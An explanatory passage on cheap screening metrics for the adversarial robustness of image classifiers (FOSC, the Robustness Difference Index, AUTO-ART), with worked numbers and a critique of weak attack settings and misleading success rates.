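Screening tools are meant to flag suspicious models before a compute-heavy attack is run. One is FOSC, the estimate of how much more PGD could raise the loss. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the image has one pixel, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness. If PGD has brightened the pixel by only 0.02, FOSC is 0.1 × 2 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.16, so the attack has stopped too early. If PGD has brightened it by the full 0.1, FOSC is zero.

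The Robustness Difference Index, from *RDI* (2025), uses no attack at all. It measures how well a network separates the classes in the features it computes for unaltered images:

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}}{\max(D_{\text{between}}, D_{\text{within}})}.$$

$D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. If these are 2 and 6, the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. Multiplying all the features by 100 doesn't change the index, so large features alone don't raise a model's score. The calculation takes about a thirtieth as long as a PGD evaluation.

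The index uses only unaltered images, however, so it can't measure how far a small change to an image moves the features. Two networks could produce identical features for every test image and get the same score, even if one were far easier to fool.

The evidence for the index also comes from weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 0.1, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by at most a quarter of the budget from its starting point. Square Attack was limited to 200 queries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. The index's strong correlation with these results shows that it can predict the outcome of a short attack, but that outcome may be quite different from true robustness.

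Talluri combines RDI and FOSC in the AUTO-ART framework and reports that RDI ranks models from the RobustBench leaderboard much as AutoAttack does. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is at least 0.81, so the two methods order about 90% of pairs of models the same way, if there are no ties. But RobustBench excludes most of the unusual defences that make attacks fail, so this is a fairly easy test. Talluri also lists vision transformers as untested, although *RDI* includes one in its experiments on small ImageNet pictures.

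AUTO-ART's 92% success rate covers only the configurations it flagged, so the tool could have missed many models that mask their gradients. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models mask their gradients, and the tool flags 25 models, 23 of them correctly. Its success rate is then 92%, even though it missed 77 of the 100. A distilled model could easily be among those 77, because its zero gradient gives it a perfect FOSC score.
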